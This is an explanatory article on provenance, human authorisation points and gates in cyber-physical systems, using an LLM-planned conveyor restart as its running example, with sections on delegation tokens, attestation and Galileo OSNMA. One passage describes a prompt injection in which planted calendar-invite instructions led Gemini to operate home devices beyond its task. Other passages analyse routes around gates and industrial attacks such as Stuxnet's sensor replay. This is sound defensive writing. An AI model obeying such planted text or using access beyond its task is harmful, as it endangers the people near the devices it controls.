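# Provenance and human authorisation points in autonomous cyber-physical systems

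## The path from sensor to actuator

A cyber-physical system connects computers, sensors and actuators so that decisions in software change the physical world. Examples range from a thermostat that switches a boiler to larger systems such as a car that brakes by itself, a robot arm on a factory floor and a chemical plant whose software opens valves. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) describes how these systems are traditionally pictured as a feedback loop, in which embedded computers monitor and control a physical process, and the process affects what the computers calculate next.

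Official definitions differ on whether people are part of the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two in its glossary entry for *cyber physical systems*. One includes human components alongside digital, analog and physical ones. The other, taken from a 2019 international standard, mentions only computation and physical processes. The wider definition is more useful wherever a person has to approve something, because that person's screen, delays and mistakes are then part of the design.

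A cyber-physical system is autonomous to the extent that it selects its own actions without a person commanding each one. Actuation is the step where a command produces a physical effect. Software can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot undo an injury caused by a conveyor, so checks have to come before actuation.

### An assembly station and its layers

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. At an assembly station where people and a robot work together, the conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A planner, here a program built on a large language model, decides that the conveyor should restart and the robot should pick the next part. It issues a RESUME command, which an operator confirms. The command goes to the station's programmable logic controller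 (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a short fixed cycle called a scan. The PLC then starts the motor.

The line also has a run mode, which the operator sets to RUN or PAUSED. The conveyor can stand still in RUN mode when nothing needs to move yet. The planner's decision assumes that the mode is RUN and that the robot's gripper is open. The PLC owns the run mode, but the planner never communicates with the PLC. The planner's assumptions refer instead to a slightly delayed copy of the plant's state in a shared database, the context store. D'Agati and colleagues tested the arrangement using software controllers with no motors wired to them, so the station is a worked example rather than a report from a factory.

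Engineers usually describe such a system as a stack of layers.

| Layer | What it does | At the station | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Turn physical quantities into readings | Gripper switch, pressure gauge | About 10 ms between readings of a fast signal |
| State estimation | Combines readings into a picture of the world | Context store | Tens to hundreds of ms |
| Planning | Chooses what to do next | Language-model planner | About a second per proposal; minutes for schedules |
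| Supervision | Permits, refuses, pauses | Operator, production software, release check | Milliseconds for software; seconds to an hour for a person |
| Controller | Drives the actuators in fixed cycles | PLC | 10 ms per scan; interlocks in under 50 ms |
| Actuator | Moves something | Conveyor motor, robot arm | Tenths of a second to seconds |

An interlock is a check inside the controller that blocks a command when a stated condition does not hold. The timings for the controller and for planning come from D'Agati and colleagues, who place the permission to release a command such as RESUME between the two, at milliseconds to seconds. The other timings are order-of-magnitude figures. For the actuator, *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second and braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, which takes three quarters of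 a second to stop.

The difference in speed between the layers matters more than the speed of any one layer, because the PLC completes about a hundred scans while the language model generates one proposal, and the state of the line may change during any of them.

Some systems combine the layers. A vision-language-action model, a learned program that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, can estimate and plan in one step, so there may be no separate estimate to inspect.

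### Evidence goes up, authority comes down

Evidence is the sensor data, estimates and status reports that a decision to act is based on. It becomes more abstract as it moves up the stack, so a voltage becomes "gripper open" and then "station ready". Authority passes down the stack, from a production order to a RESUME command to a current in a motor, and becomes more concrete at each step.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, draws systems this way. In its diagrams, a higher position means more control and authority, downward arrows are commands, and upward arrows are feedback. A layer in the middle both gives and receives commands. Cockpit automation commands the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the crew, much as the PLC commands the motor and takes commands from the supervision layer. Each controller acts on a process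 model, the handbook's term for the controller's internal beliefs about what it controls. If the model is wrong, for example if it has the car in Park when the car is in Reverse, the controller can issue an unsafe command.

An arrow in a control diagram shows only that the designers intend a channel to exist, not that the layer below obeys the command or that the feedback arrives and is accurate. One arrow may also stand for many components. For example, a command to a remotely piloted drone can pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. Each of these is a hand-over that can drop the age of a reading, its uncertainty or the conditions on a permission.

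A reading's age is the first information lost on the way from sensor to actuator. Each reading describes the moment the sensor took it, but a copy without a time stamp looks current. Time stamps help only if the machines' clocks agree. When D'Agati and colleagues compared two of their computers with public time servers, one was within 4 ms and the other within about 55 ms. A 55 ms error is harmless for a decision that stays valid for seconds but serious for one that expires in a tenth of a second. Even a fresh reading doesn't guarantee that an action will still be appropriate when it takes effect, since the operator can pause the line a millisecond after the decision. The time between deciding or approving an action and its effect is called the execution gap.

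Uncertainty is harder to carry along the path from sensor to actuator. In *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024) distinguish the ground truth, the world as an all-knowing observer would see it, from the beliefs a system forms through its sensors. They ask that the two differ by no more than a margin set by the goal, after a bounded delay. Their example car, driving at 60 miles per hour, registers sunny weather when light rain has begun, overestimates its distance to a neighbouring car and underestimates that car's speed. Merging radio messages with a system's own perception can distort its picture in both space and time, even when no component has failed.

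Damm and colleagues attach a confidence level to each belief, with a justification such as agreement between independent sensors. That confidence is lost when the next layer takes only the value, so "probably a truck" becomes "truck". Niazi and colleagues, writing about policing and welfare systems, describe decisions made this way as "confident in form but fragile in substance".

The conditions on a permission are lost between the planner and the actuator because an ordinary command specifies what the actuator should do, but not the assumptions behind it. For example, the planner may permit a restart "provided that the line is in RUN mode and the gripper is open" but send only RESUME. D'Agati and colleagues mention a worse case, in which a planner requests reduced speed as a fallback but the receiving software has no such function, so the original restart silently replaces the cautious one.

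### Provenance, gates and the human in the loop

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or a decision came from, what happened to it, and who or what did it. Such records can be written as graphs using a standard model. For "gripper open", the record would name the switch, the PLC input that read it, the time, and the program that copied the value to the context store. A later layer or an investigator can use it to recover much of the information that would otherwise be lost in the hand-overs.

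An authorisation point is a place in the system where an action may not proceed until a person or a policy has approved it. A gate is the software or hardware that enforces this. People often use the two terms as synonyms, which hides the common problem of authorisation points without gates. For example, a written rule that a supervisor must approve any restart creates an authorisation point. But if the PLC will start the motor on any well-formed command from the network, there is no gate, and the rule works only while everyone follows it.

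In policy approval, people write a rule beforehand, such as "no restart unless the line is in RUN mode", and a machine applies it to each action, so no one has to approve the action at the time. People exercise judgement only when they write the rule, which also applies to cases they did not foresee.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the planner's RESUME waits until the operator confirms it. With a human on the loop, the conveyor restarts without approval, and the operator can only supervise and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the action. These labels apply to kinds of action rather than whole machines. The same operator may have to approve every restart, only supervise the robot as it picks parts, and have no role in an interlock that acts in under 50 ms, faster than a person can react.

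Having a human in the loop does not guarantee effective oversight. Niazi and colleagues cite studies in which people under time pressure check a machine's output less, and cases in which an operator is formally responsible for an outcome they had no meaningful power over.

### Genuine, permitted, safe

Discussions of "authorised" machines regularly treat three questions as one, although their answers can differ: whether the evidence is genuine, whether the action is permitted, and whether the action is safe.

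Evidence is genuine if it comes from the device it names and nobody altered it on the way, but it can still be false. Damm and colleagues give the example of radar in a tunnel, which produces "ghost objects" when its waves bounce off the walls. A cryptographic signature on the radar's message would prove that the radar sent it, but the message would still contain the ghost object.

An action is permitted if an authorised person or rule allows it. A harmless action may still not be permitted. For example, if the operator pauses and resumes the line while a RESUME command is waiting, everything is back in order when the command arrives, but the site may require a new decision after any interruption.

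The reverse case, permitted but unsafe, is the one that hurts people. Take the warehouse robot in Or again, with the instruction to move to a target pallet. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·τ + v²/(2a) + margin,

where v is its speed, τ the delay between perception and control, and a its braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and a margin of 0.2 metres, this comes to 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If something blocks the robot's view and the clearance it can rely on shrinks to 0.8 metres, the robot must not go. But the instruction is innocent, so a filter for harmful requests passes it. A low-level controller working from an out-of-date map may accept the speed too.

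The carefully designed software that D'Agati and colleagues built checks that the assumptions stated with a command still hold. It relies on rules the operator adds to ensure that the command states every assumption the site requires, and on separate safety-rated equipment for torque limits, collision envelopes and certified stops. The prototype does not authenticate the planners or the programs that write to the context store, so it cannot verify that the evidence is genuine. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A claim that a product "authorises every action" should be examined in the same way, by separating what the product checks from what it leaves to others.

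### How the restart can go wrong

The lecture slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* reproduce Leveson's list of four ways a command can be hazardous. At the station, these would be a missing stop while someone's hand is on the belt, a restart onto a jam, a restart that comes too early or too late, and a conveyor that runs past the pick position or stops short of it. Any of the following steps can produce one of these failures.

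1. A sensor gives a wrong value or none. The gripper switch sticks, the jam lies outside the detector's range, or someone feeds in a false value on purpose.
2. The copy in the context store lags behind the PLC. It can also miss a change altogether, if a program alters the line mode without writing to the store.
3. The planner draws a wrong picture from correct data, or leaves out the one assumption that counts. A later check that tests only the stated assumptions will not notice.
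4. While the model computes, or while its proposal waits on the screen, the operator pauses the line to clear a jam. Or the manufacturing execution system, the software that hands out production orders, switches the station to another product variant. The command is still well formed, but the situation it was meant for has gone.
5. The operator pauses the line and resumes it before the command arrives. The state looks untouched, though someone may have moved a part.
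6. The person who confirms sees the planner's summary and not the line. After many correct proposals that person may have stopped looking, and a colleague at the other end may have just pressed pause.
7. On its way to the PLC the message arrives late, arrives twice because the sender tried again after a timeout, or meets a contradictory command from another program for the same conveyor.
8. The PLC executes a command whose conditions changed after the last check. Or the motor fails to start and no report comes back, so that the log shows a restart that never took place.

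A missed restart loses some production, but D'Agati and colleagues note that a restart released onto a line that an operator has just paused may move a robot arm toward that operator.

### Why learned planners raise the stakes

All of these failures can happen without artificial intelligence, since operators have always pressed buttons late and schedulers have always worked from old data. But for most of the history of automation, engineers could read the rules of the programs that proposed physical actions. Learned models now propose actions too, and Or, who heads the company STATE16, states formally that a model rating an action as likely does not imply that the action should be authorised. He uses the term silent failure for a system that acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. The software runs normally, so it does not crash or raise an alarm.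 He argues from a literature review, not a count of incidents, so his paper is better evidence for the mechanism than for its frequency.

D'Agati and colleagues also see the interval between decision and actuation widening. Commands now come from vision systems, learned policies and extended-reality headsets, which specify how long a decision stays valid in different ways or not at all. Queues and remote calls separate the components, and operators, production software and other autonomous programs keep changing the plant during that interval.

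In 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for owners of critical infrastructure. The risks the agencies name include process models that drift away from the plant they are supposed to describe and ways around the established safety processes.

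## Finding out who or what can cause an action

System diagrams rarely show the ways around a safety process that the nine agencies warn about, because designers draw the route they intend. To build an inventory, the analyst works backwards from one physical effect, asking what could directly cause it, then what could directly cause each of those causes, until every branch ends at a person, a program or a device.

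For the conveyor, the effect is that the belt moves. Starting from "the PLC sends a start signal" would be too narrow, because a belt on an incline may also move when someone releases the brake. The branches below reflect how factories commonly fit a conveyor and do not come from D'Agati and colleagues.

- The motor drive runs the motor when the PLC signals it. It also runs the motor when someone switches the drive to local control and presses start on its keypad.
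- The PLC sends its signal when its program accepts a RESUME. An engineer with the programming software can also force the output on, or load a different program.
- A RESUME can come from the release check, the panel beside the line or a remote console. If the PLC does not check senders, it can come from any machine on the network that can form the message.
- The release check passes a command when the context store holds the right values, so any program that writes to the store can influence the result.
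- The suppliers of the drive, the PLC and the planner may each have remote access for maintenance. Administrators can reset the passwords of everyone else on the list.

Firmware updates and password resets belong on the list because they change who can move things. They are easy to leave out because they don't move anything themselves.

### Separate powers

"Authority over the conveyor" is too broad an entry for such a list. An operator who is allowed to confirm a restart usually can't change the rule that restarts have to meet, and the engineer who writes that rule may never confirm a restart. The table splits the authority over a restart into six powers, and its last column lists the possible holders of each power to check on site.

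| Power | What it allows | Intended holder | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put a restart forward | Planner | Production software, other programs on the network |
| Approve | Confirm this one restart | Operator | Anyone at a screen the operator left logged in |
| Execute | Make the belt move | PLC, after the release check | Engineer forcing an output, technician at the drive's keypad |
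| Veto | Block a restart on a given route | Release check, interlock, operator | Safety technician |
| Revoke | Withdraw an approval before its use | Operator | Shift supervisor, administrator of the release check |
| Change the policy | Rewrite the rules for later restarts | Controls engineer | Supplier with update rights, anyone who can load a PLC program |

A veto blocks only the routes that pass through it. The interlock in the PLC program can't stop a technician from running the motor using the drive's keypad, but an emergency stop that cuts power to the drive blocks every electrical route.

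*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that issues software agents permits with a validity period. An operator can revoke a permit to prevent its later use, but this does not affect an action that has already finished. For a conveyor, revocation is therefore useless unless it arrives within the execution gap.

### Which combinations are enough

A list of powers doesn't show who can move the belt, because most ways of moving it require several powers together. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives a procedure for working this out. It divides authority more finely, into nine types. For example, it separates authorisation (a rule allows this sort of request) from approval (someone affirms this particular request), and it adds control over the evidence about an action. It doesn't list revoking as a separate type.

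The analyst first chooses one concrete action and defines the change of state that counts as the action happening. The analyst then sorts every component into trust domains. A trust domain is a set of things that can be compromised together because they share an administrator, an update key or a way of recovering passwords. Three managers who must each approve a payment count as one domain if the same help desk can reset all three logins.

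Next, the analyst lists every complete route to the action, including routes that begin with an update, a recovery or an override. Wu and colleagues call such a route a witness. For each route w, Req(w) is the set of domains whose cooperation it needs. A group of domains X can then cause the action a if it contains everything that at least one route needs:

X can cause a ⇔ there is a feasible route w with Req(w) ⊆ X.

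The last step deletes every group that contains a smaller sufficient group. What remains are the minimal groups.

Wu and colleagues analyse a device that signs digital messages. Normally, one domain issues the command and another, the device's boundary, accepts it and signs, so neither can act alone. A third domain, maintenance, can install its own firmware and sign directly, bypassing the boundary, which looks final on the diagram. The minimal groups that can produce a signature are therefore {command, boundary} and {maintenance}.

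The result is worse for the assembly station. Suppose the intended restart needs the planner's domain, the operator's domain and the control engineers' domain, which runs both the release check and the PLC, but the engineers can also force the output alone. Then {engineers} is a minimal group, and the three-party group is not minimal because it contains {engineers}. The arrangement may still be sensible, since someone has to be able to repair the line, but nobody should describe it as requiring three parties.

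Wu and colleagues also ask four questions about any gate that a designer calls final: whether the people or programs upstream of it can change its rules, whether they can supply everything it needs to approve an action, whether they can switch it off, and whether there is a route around it. The second question raises a problem for the station, because a program that can both write to the context store and send commands may be able to satisfy the machine-checked conditions without touching the release check. The operator's confirmation is then the only required input that comes from outside that program.

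Whether every command passes through an interlock and whether the interlock can refuse a command are separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same equipment. In one constructed case, device commands normally pass through an interlock, but diagnostic firmware opens a route around it while it is still working. In another variant, someone forces the interlock never to refuse, so every command still passes through it and none is stopped. A test that checks only whether commands reach the interlock would miss the second fault.

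The longest example is Havenlon's own product, a hardware signing device. In the model of its firmware, an ordinary signature needs five domains, including a user and a cloud service that each sign the request. But the attached Linux computer can overwrite the certificates the device uses to check those two signatures. It can then sign in place of the user and the cloud service, which reduces the number of domains needed from five to three, though the Linux computer still can't complete the signature alone.

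Access control can already determine whether a rule permits a request, and fault trees and attack trees show which combinations of events lead to an outcome. Wu and colleagues join these tools for a single action, count maintenance and recovery as ordinary routes to it, and count independent controllers instead of boxes. They claim no new mathematics. The last two steps are probably the most useful for someone judging a plant, and they can be done with pencil and paper.

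The limits are substantial, and the paper states most of them. The procedure can't discover a debug port that nobody listed. Sorting into domains is a matter of judgement, and domains that look separate may collude or fail together. The three authors built the comparison cases to differ in one respect each, so the cases show that the method separates those situations but give little evidence of how well analysts would find the routes in a real factory. Nobody recorded how long the analyses took. All three authors work for Havenlon, which funded the work. The preprint has had no peer review, and the firmware behind the main example isn't public.

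### Lending authority to a program

The planner at the station has only the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. If it logs in with the operator's password, neither the PLC nor anyone reading the records later can distinguish its actions from the operator's.

A delegation token avoids this. It is a signed piece of data that names both parties and limits what the program may do. Okta, which sells identity-management software, gives an example for a factory maintenance program, using the 2020 internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The token names the person (a technician, Jane), the program acting for her (maintenance-agent-7), the service that should accept the token (the factory's programming interface), the permitted action (write to an actuator) and the expiry time. For physical operations, Okta recommends a lifetime of 5 to 60 minutes.

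Okta describes the permission in its example as covering one specific resource, but the token specifies only the factory's interface and a general right to write to actuators. Unless the interface applies a narrower rule itself, maintenance-agent-7 could move any actuator connected to the interface. A token for the restart should specify the conveyor and the RESUME command.

Programs also delegate to other programs. The rule here is that a delegate may pass on less than it received, and never more. If the first token allows actions A₁ on resources R₁ until time t₁, then any token derived from it has to satisfy

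A₂ ⊆ A₁, R₂ ⊆ R₁ and t₂ ≤ t₁.

Suppose the operator gives the planner permission, valid for thirty minutes, to resume or slow the conveyor. The planner may then let a scheduling program resume it within the next two minutes. It can't pass on control of the robot arm, which it never had, or permission lasting an hour, which would outlast its own. The 2020 standard leaves the server that issues the new token to enforce these limits. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, build the rule into the cryptography, so that any holder can add restrictions but can't remove them.

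The standard also lets a token list the earlier programs in a chain, but only as provenance. The receiver may base its decision only on the person and the program now acting. Not every proposal requires a decision to be linked to an accountable human. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, makes that link an optional field.

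Okta describes a case from August 2025 that shows the purpose of narrow delegation. Researchers planted instructions in a Google Calendar invitation, and Google's Gemini assistant followed them and operated lights, shutters and a boiler. The invitation granted no permission to control these devices, but the assistant already had it and used it during a task that needed only permission to read a calendar.

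### How many actions pass the gate

A token is useless if the device at the end doesn't ask for one, and many industrial controllers don't. The gate then has to sit in front of the controller, which raises the question of how much goes past it. Fatmi defines authorisation coverage as

coverage = actions with an external effect that the gate evaluated ÷ all actions with an external effect.

Fatmi's gate permits, defers or denies each proposed action. The component that carries out the action is supposed to reject anything without a signed permit for exactly that action. Each route that reaches the actuator without a permit counts only in the fraction's denominator.

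Suppose the conveyor starts 1,000 times in a month. The release check handles 970 starts, and technicians make the other 30 from the drive's keypad. Coverage is 97%, but if the technicians use the keypad when they are clearing jams, the uncovered 3% are the starts made when hands are nearest the belt. Coverage is therefore of little use for judging risk unless it is broken down by route.

Fatmi measured coverage on a single developer's computer, using synthetic requests and a slightly different formula that subtracts the share of attempts executed without a valid permit from 1. Coverage was 0.9993 in normal running and 0.9987 when the test added deliberate bypass attempts. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that none of tens of thousands of bypass attempts succeeded, because coverage would be exactly 1 if nothing ran without a permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to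 injected faults and to probes that never received permits, which suggests that the count includes some attempts that the system blocked. The figures come from the developer's own tests and do not measure coverage in a plant where other wires lead to the motor.

The denominator is the difficult part of the fraction to measure, because the gate's own log doesn't record actions that bypassed the gate. Fatmi argues that execution logs don't reveal such blind spots afterwards. Measurement is somewhat easier in a factory, where the drive may keep its own count of motor starts, or an engineer can put a current sensor on the motor cable and compare its count with the number of permits. Even perfect agreement would show only that nobody used another route during the period counted. A maintenance connection unused for years leaves measured coverage at 100% but still appears in the analysis of Wu and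 colleagues, so a site needs both the count and the inventory.

Where the gate runs also affects who can cause an action, although, as Fatmi says, it doesn't affect the meaning of a decision. Fatmi allows the gate to run inside the agent's program, beside it on the same computer, or as a separate service. If the gate shares a computer with the planner, whoever takes over that computer may control both. Fatmi concedes that the built-in version assumes the host hasn't been compromised.

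Other designs depend on the same condition. Zagarella writes that a check which can be bypassed gives no assurance, however well it grades risk. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), one layer proposes an action, another decides, a third issues the authorisation and an enforcement point verifies it. The guarantee assumes that every path to execution has a correct enforcement point, that nobody has stolen the keys, and that the executed action is identical to the verified one. None of these designs establishes that the condition holds at a given site, so somebody has to look there for paths that bypass the check.

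### What official investigations found

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of an oil refinery. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the process, and they shut the plant down when it becomes dangerous. Engineers could load a new program only when a physical key switch on the controller was in the PROGRAM position, so turning the key in effect authorised the change. But the key had been left in that position, so anyone with access to the engineering workstation could load a program, and the attackers gained access remotely. According to the US government's analysis of the malware, *HatMan*, the implanted code could afterwards change the controller's memory whatever the key's position. A US indictment attributes two automatic emergency shutdowns to the intrusion. An inventory of who could change the safety program would have needed to record the key's actual position,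 and would have shown that access to one remotely reachable computer was enough.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by using the operators' own route to the breakers. The US industrial-control response team, ICS-CERT, reported in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that outsiders opened breakers at three distribution companies through remote administration tools or the companies' own control software. The companies believed that the attackers had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. In the terms of the table above, one login could be used to propose, approve and execute an action, so an approval step on the same console would have added little protection. The attackers also corrupted the firmware of communication devices at substations, which hampered remote recovery. An inventory would have listed remote access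 as a way to open a breaker, and the hand-operated switches at the substations as the way to close it again.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, although nobody had broken into any system. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, a Tupolev and a Boeing were at the same altitude when a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's on-board collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller couldn't see the automatic instructions on his screen. The investigators found the rules for such a conflict incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's flight manual treated the automatic system as secondary to the controller. A list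 of everything entitled to command a change of altitude would have included both the controller and the automatic system, with no agreed order of priority between them. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic instruction.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system can take control without the pilot's approval, but the pilot can override it. The US Air Force fielded the system in 2014, after developing it with NASA and Lockheed Martin. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It doesn't ask first because the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented. To avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, it waits until about the last moment when recovery is still possible, and it returns control afterwards. The terrain map also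 belongs in the inventory, because anyone who edits it can change when the system takes over.

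## Checking that a sensor reading is what it claims to be

A gate that requires a "gripper open" reading before it releases a restart is only as reliable as the evidence for that reading. Five questions apply to any single reading, and each needs its own check.

| Question | Usual check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which device sent it? | A secret key stored in the device | Someone copied the key, or the device belongs to another line |
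| What software does the device run? | Attestation | The approved software has a fault |
| Did anyone alter the message? | A signature or authentication code | Someone changed the value before the device signed it |
| How old is it? | A time stamp, counter or challenge | The device held the value for an hour before signing it |
| Is the value physically plausible? | Comparison with a prediction | The value is false but close to the prediction |

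A digital signature is a number that a device computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Many industrial devices use a message authentication code (MAC) instead, because it takes less computing. With a MAC, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. The receiver can tell that the message came from a holder of the key, but can't prove to anyone else that the sender made it, because the receiver could have made it too. This matters if the reading is needed as evidence after an accident.

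Both methods need a device that can store a key and compute. The simplest gripper switch can do neither, because it is only a contact at the end of a wire. The PLC reads the voltage and could sign a statement that the input was high at a given time, but the signature would not protect the signal on the wire between the gripper and the input terminal.

### Attestation

A device may hold the right key and still run a program that someone has tampered with. Attestation addresses this with signed evidence about the device's identity and software. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023. The RFC defines three main roles. The attester is the device under examination, the verifier appraises its evidence, and the relying party uses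 the verifier's result to make a decision.

Suppose the station has a more modern gripper with a small networked controller that reports its own state. The controller is the attester, a plant server is the verifier, and the release check is the relying party.

1. When the gripper controller starts, code in its read-only memory computes a fingerprint of the next program to run. That program does the same for the one after it, so each stage measures the next before starting it.
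2. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use.
3. A protected part of the controller signs the fingerprints together with the nonce, using a key that the rest of the controller can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, relying on a statement from the manufacturer about how the device protects its key. It then checks the nonce and compares the fingerprints with reference values, which are known-good fingerprints from the software's supplier.
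5. The verifier signs a result, for example that the controller complies with the plant's policy.
6. The release check applies its own rule to that result and accepts or refuses the controller's readings.

The nonce shows that the controller signed the evidence after the challenge, but not that the measurements are equally recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may measure its software at start-up, store the fingerprints and sign them much later. If someone alters the running program in memory after start-up, the stored fingerprints still match.

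The RFC describes three ways to judge a message's age, one of which is to use nonces. A device with a trustworthy clock can instead sign a time stamp. Alternatively, a separate service can send every participant a new identifier at regular intervals, so that a message with an old identifier can be recognised as old. None of these methods rules out a change in the device's state immediately after it signs.

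The RFC describes two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the device obtains a result in advance and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the device's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. A controller with a 10 ms scan can't wait for a remote server, so the passport model with a short validity period probably fits better near the actuator. If the verifier is unreachable and no valid result exists, the relying party doesn't accept the device.

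A device can be healthy without being authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, an identical gripper controller on the neighbouring line would pass the station's software check, so the release check also needs a list of the particular devices it may accept. The scheme also depends on the signing key staying secret, which is harder in cheap devices. The RFC notes that the only real isolation in a device as simple as a Bluetooth speaker may be its sturdy housing.

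Attestation can protect the controller as well as the gate. In one of the RFC's use cases, dangerous physical equipment accepts commands only from devices and programs that have passed attestation. At the station, the computer running the planner would have to pass attestation before the PLC accepted a RESUME from it.

Buyers should ask what "supports attestation" means for a given product. RFC 9334 is an informational document that defines roles and concepts but no message formats. A proposed common format for reference values was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

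### Satellite navigation and delayed keys

A vehicle that navigates by satellite can't send the satellite a nonce, because its receiver only listens. The satellites can't share a secret key with billions of receivers either, since the key would leak. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, solves this with a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which releases each key only after broadcasting the data it authenticates.

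Each satellite broadcasts navigation data, including its orbit and clock corrections. Some satellites also broadcast tags, which are shortened MACs computed with a key the system has not yet released. A tag can cover another satellite's data, so satellites that don't broadcast tags can be included too. About 30 seconds later the satellites broadcast the key, and the receiver uses it to recompute the tag and compares the result with the tag it received.

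The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain,

Kᵢ = H(Kᵢ₊₁),

where H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Galileo generates the last key first and releases the keys in the opposite order. Applying H repeatedly to a newly released key must therefore lead back to the root key K₀, which carries an ordinary digital signature. Nobody can use the released keys to compute the next one.

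The design is complicated because the service has little bandwidth. According to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025), it has 40 bits every two seconds, or 600 bits every 30 seconds. A single ordinary 512-bit signature would take up most of that. Receivers must verify at least 40 bits of tag for each set of navigation data, so a random guess would pass about once in a trillion attempts.

Once a key is public, anyone can compute valid tags with it, so a receiver can trust a tag only if it arrived before the key was released. The receiver needs an independent clock to check this. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require a clock within 30 seconds of Galileo's time. Receivers with less accurate clocks can use slower tags, whose keys are released a further 300 seconds later. A receiver whose clock is too inaccurate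 even for the slower tags must not use OSNMA.

The guidelines warn that setting a receiver's clock from the satellite signal is risky, because a time computed from authenticated navigation data isn't itself authenticated. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two commercial and two software-based receivers, and all four accepted false positions as authenticated when their clocks weren't trustworthy. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) expects autonomous cars to check their clocks continuously against a server, while aircraft may have to rely on accurate on-board clocks between periodic maintenance sessions.

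Galileo declared its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a smart tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service allows a receiver to identify data that fail authentication, but does not prevent spoofing (the broadcast of false signals) or protect against jamming. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits it to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. A self-driving truck could therefore use OSNMA as one input, but its designers can't base a safety case on it alone.

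OSNMA also authenticates only the content of the messages, not the arrival times of the signals. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, and an error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. In its guidelines, the European Union therefore tells users not to regard the computed position as authenticated. It suggests further checks, such as looking for abnormal signal power, comparing the computed movement with what the vehicle can physically do, and using several antennas to find the direction a signal comes from.

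A second Galileo service will authenticate the distance measurement too. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began in December 2025, and Galileo intends to encrypt the relevant signal on nearly all its satellites within 2026. As of August 2026, the service's interface document and receiver guidelines had not yet been published.

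### Genuine readings that are false

OSNMA authenticates a satellite's message whether the satellite's status is "Healthy", "Marginal" or "Unhealthy". This is right because a receiver also needs to know that a warning is genuine. But, as with the radar's ghost objects, a signature proves who reported a value, not that the value is true. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) makes the same point about evidence of a device's integrity.

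The simplest way to falsify a sensor reading is to change the physical conditions around the sensor. A heat source beside a thermometer, a magnet near a magnetic switch or a bright light in front of a camera changes the reading without any change to the software. Researchers have also used sound to disturb the accelerometers in phones and drones. The device then measures, signs and sends the false value as it normally would, and its software passes attestation because nobody has altered it.

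Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes a version that infected the controllers protecting the centrifuges against excess pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The original protection program kept running but received the recorded values, so it did not intervene, and the operators saw a normal process.

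A signature on the controller's messages to the control room wouldn't have helped, because the controller itself would have signed the recorded values and given them a fresh time stamp. Attestation might have exposed the altered program, but only if the malware couldn't tamper with the component taking the fingerprints. A check that each pressure was in its usual range would also have passed, because every value was a genuine earlier reading.

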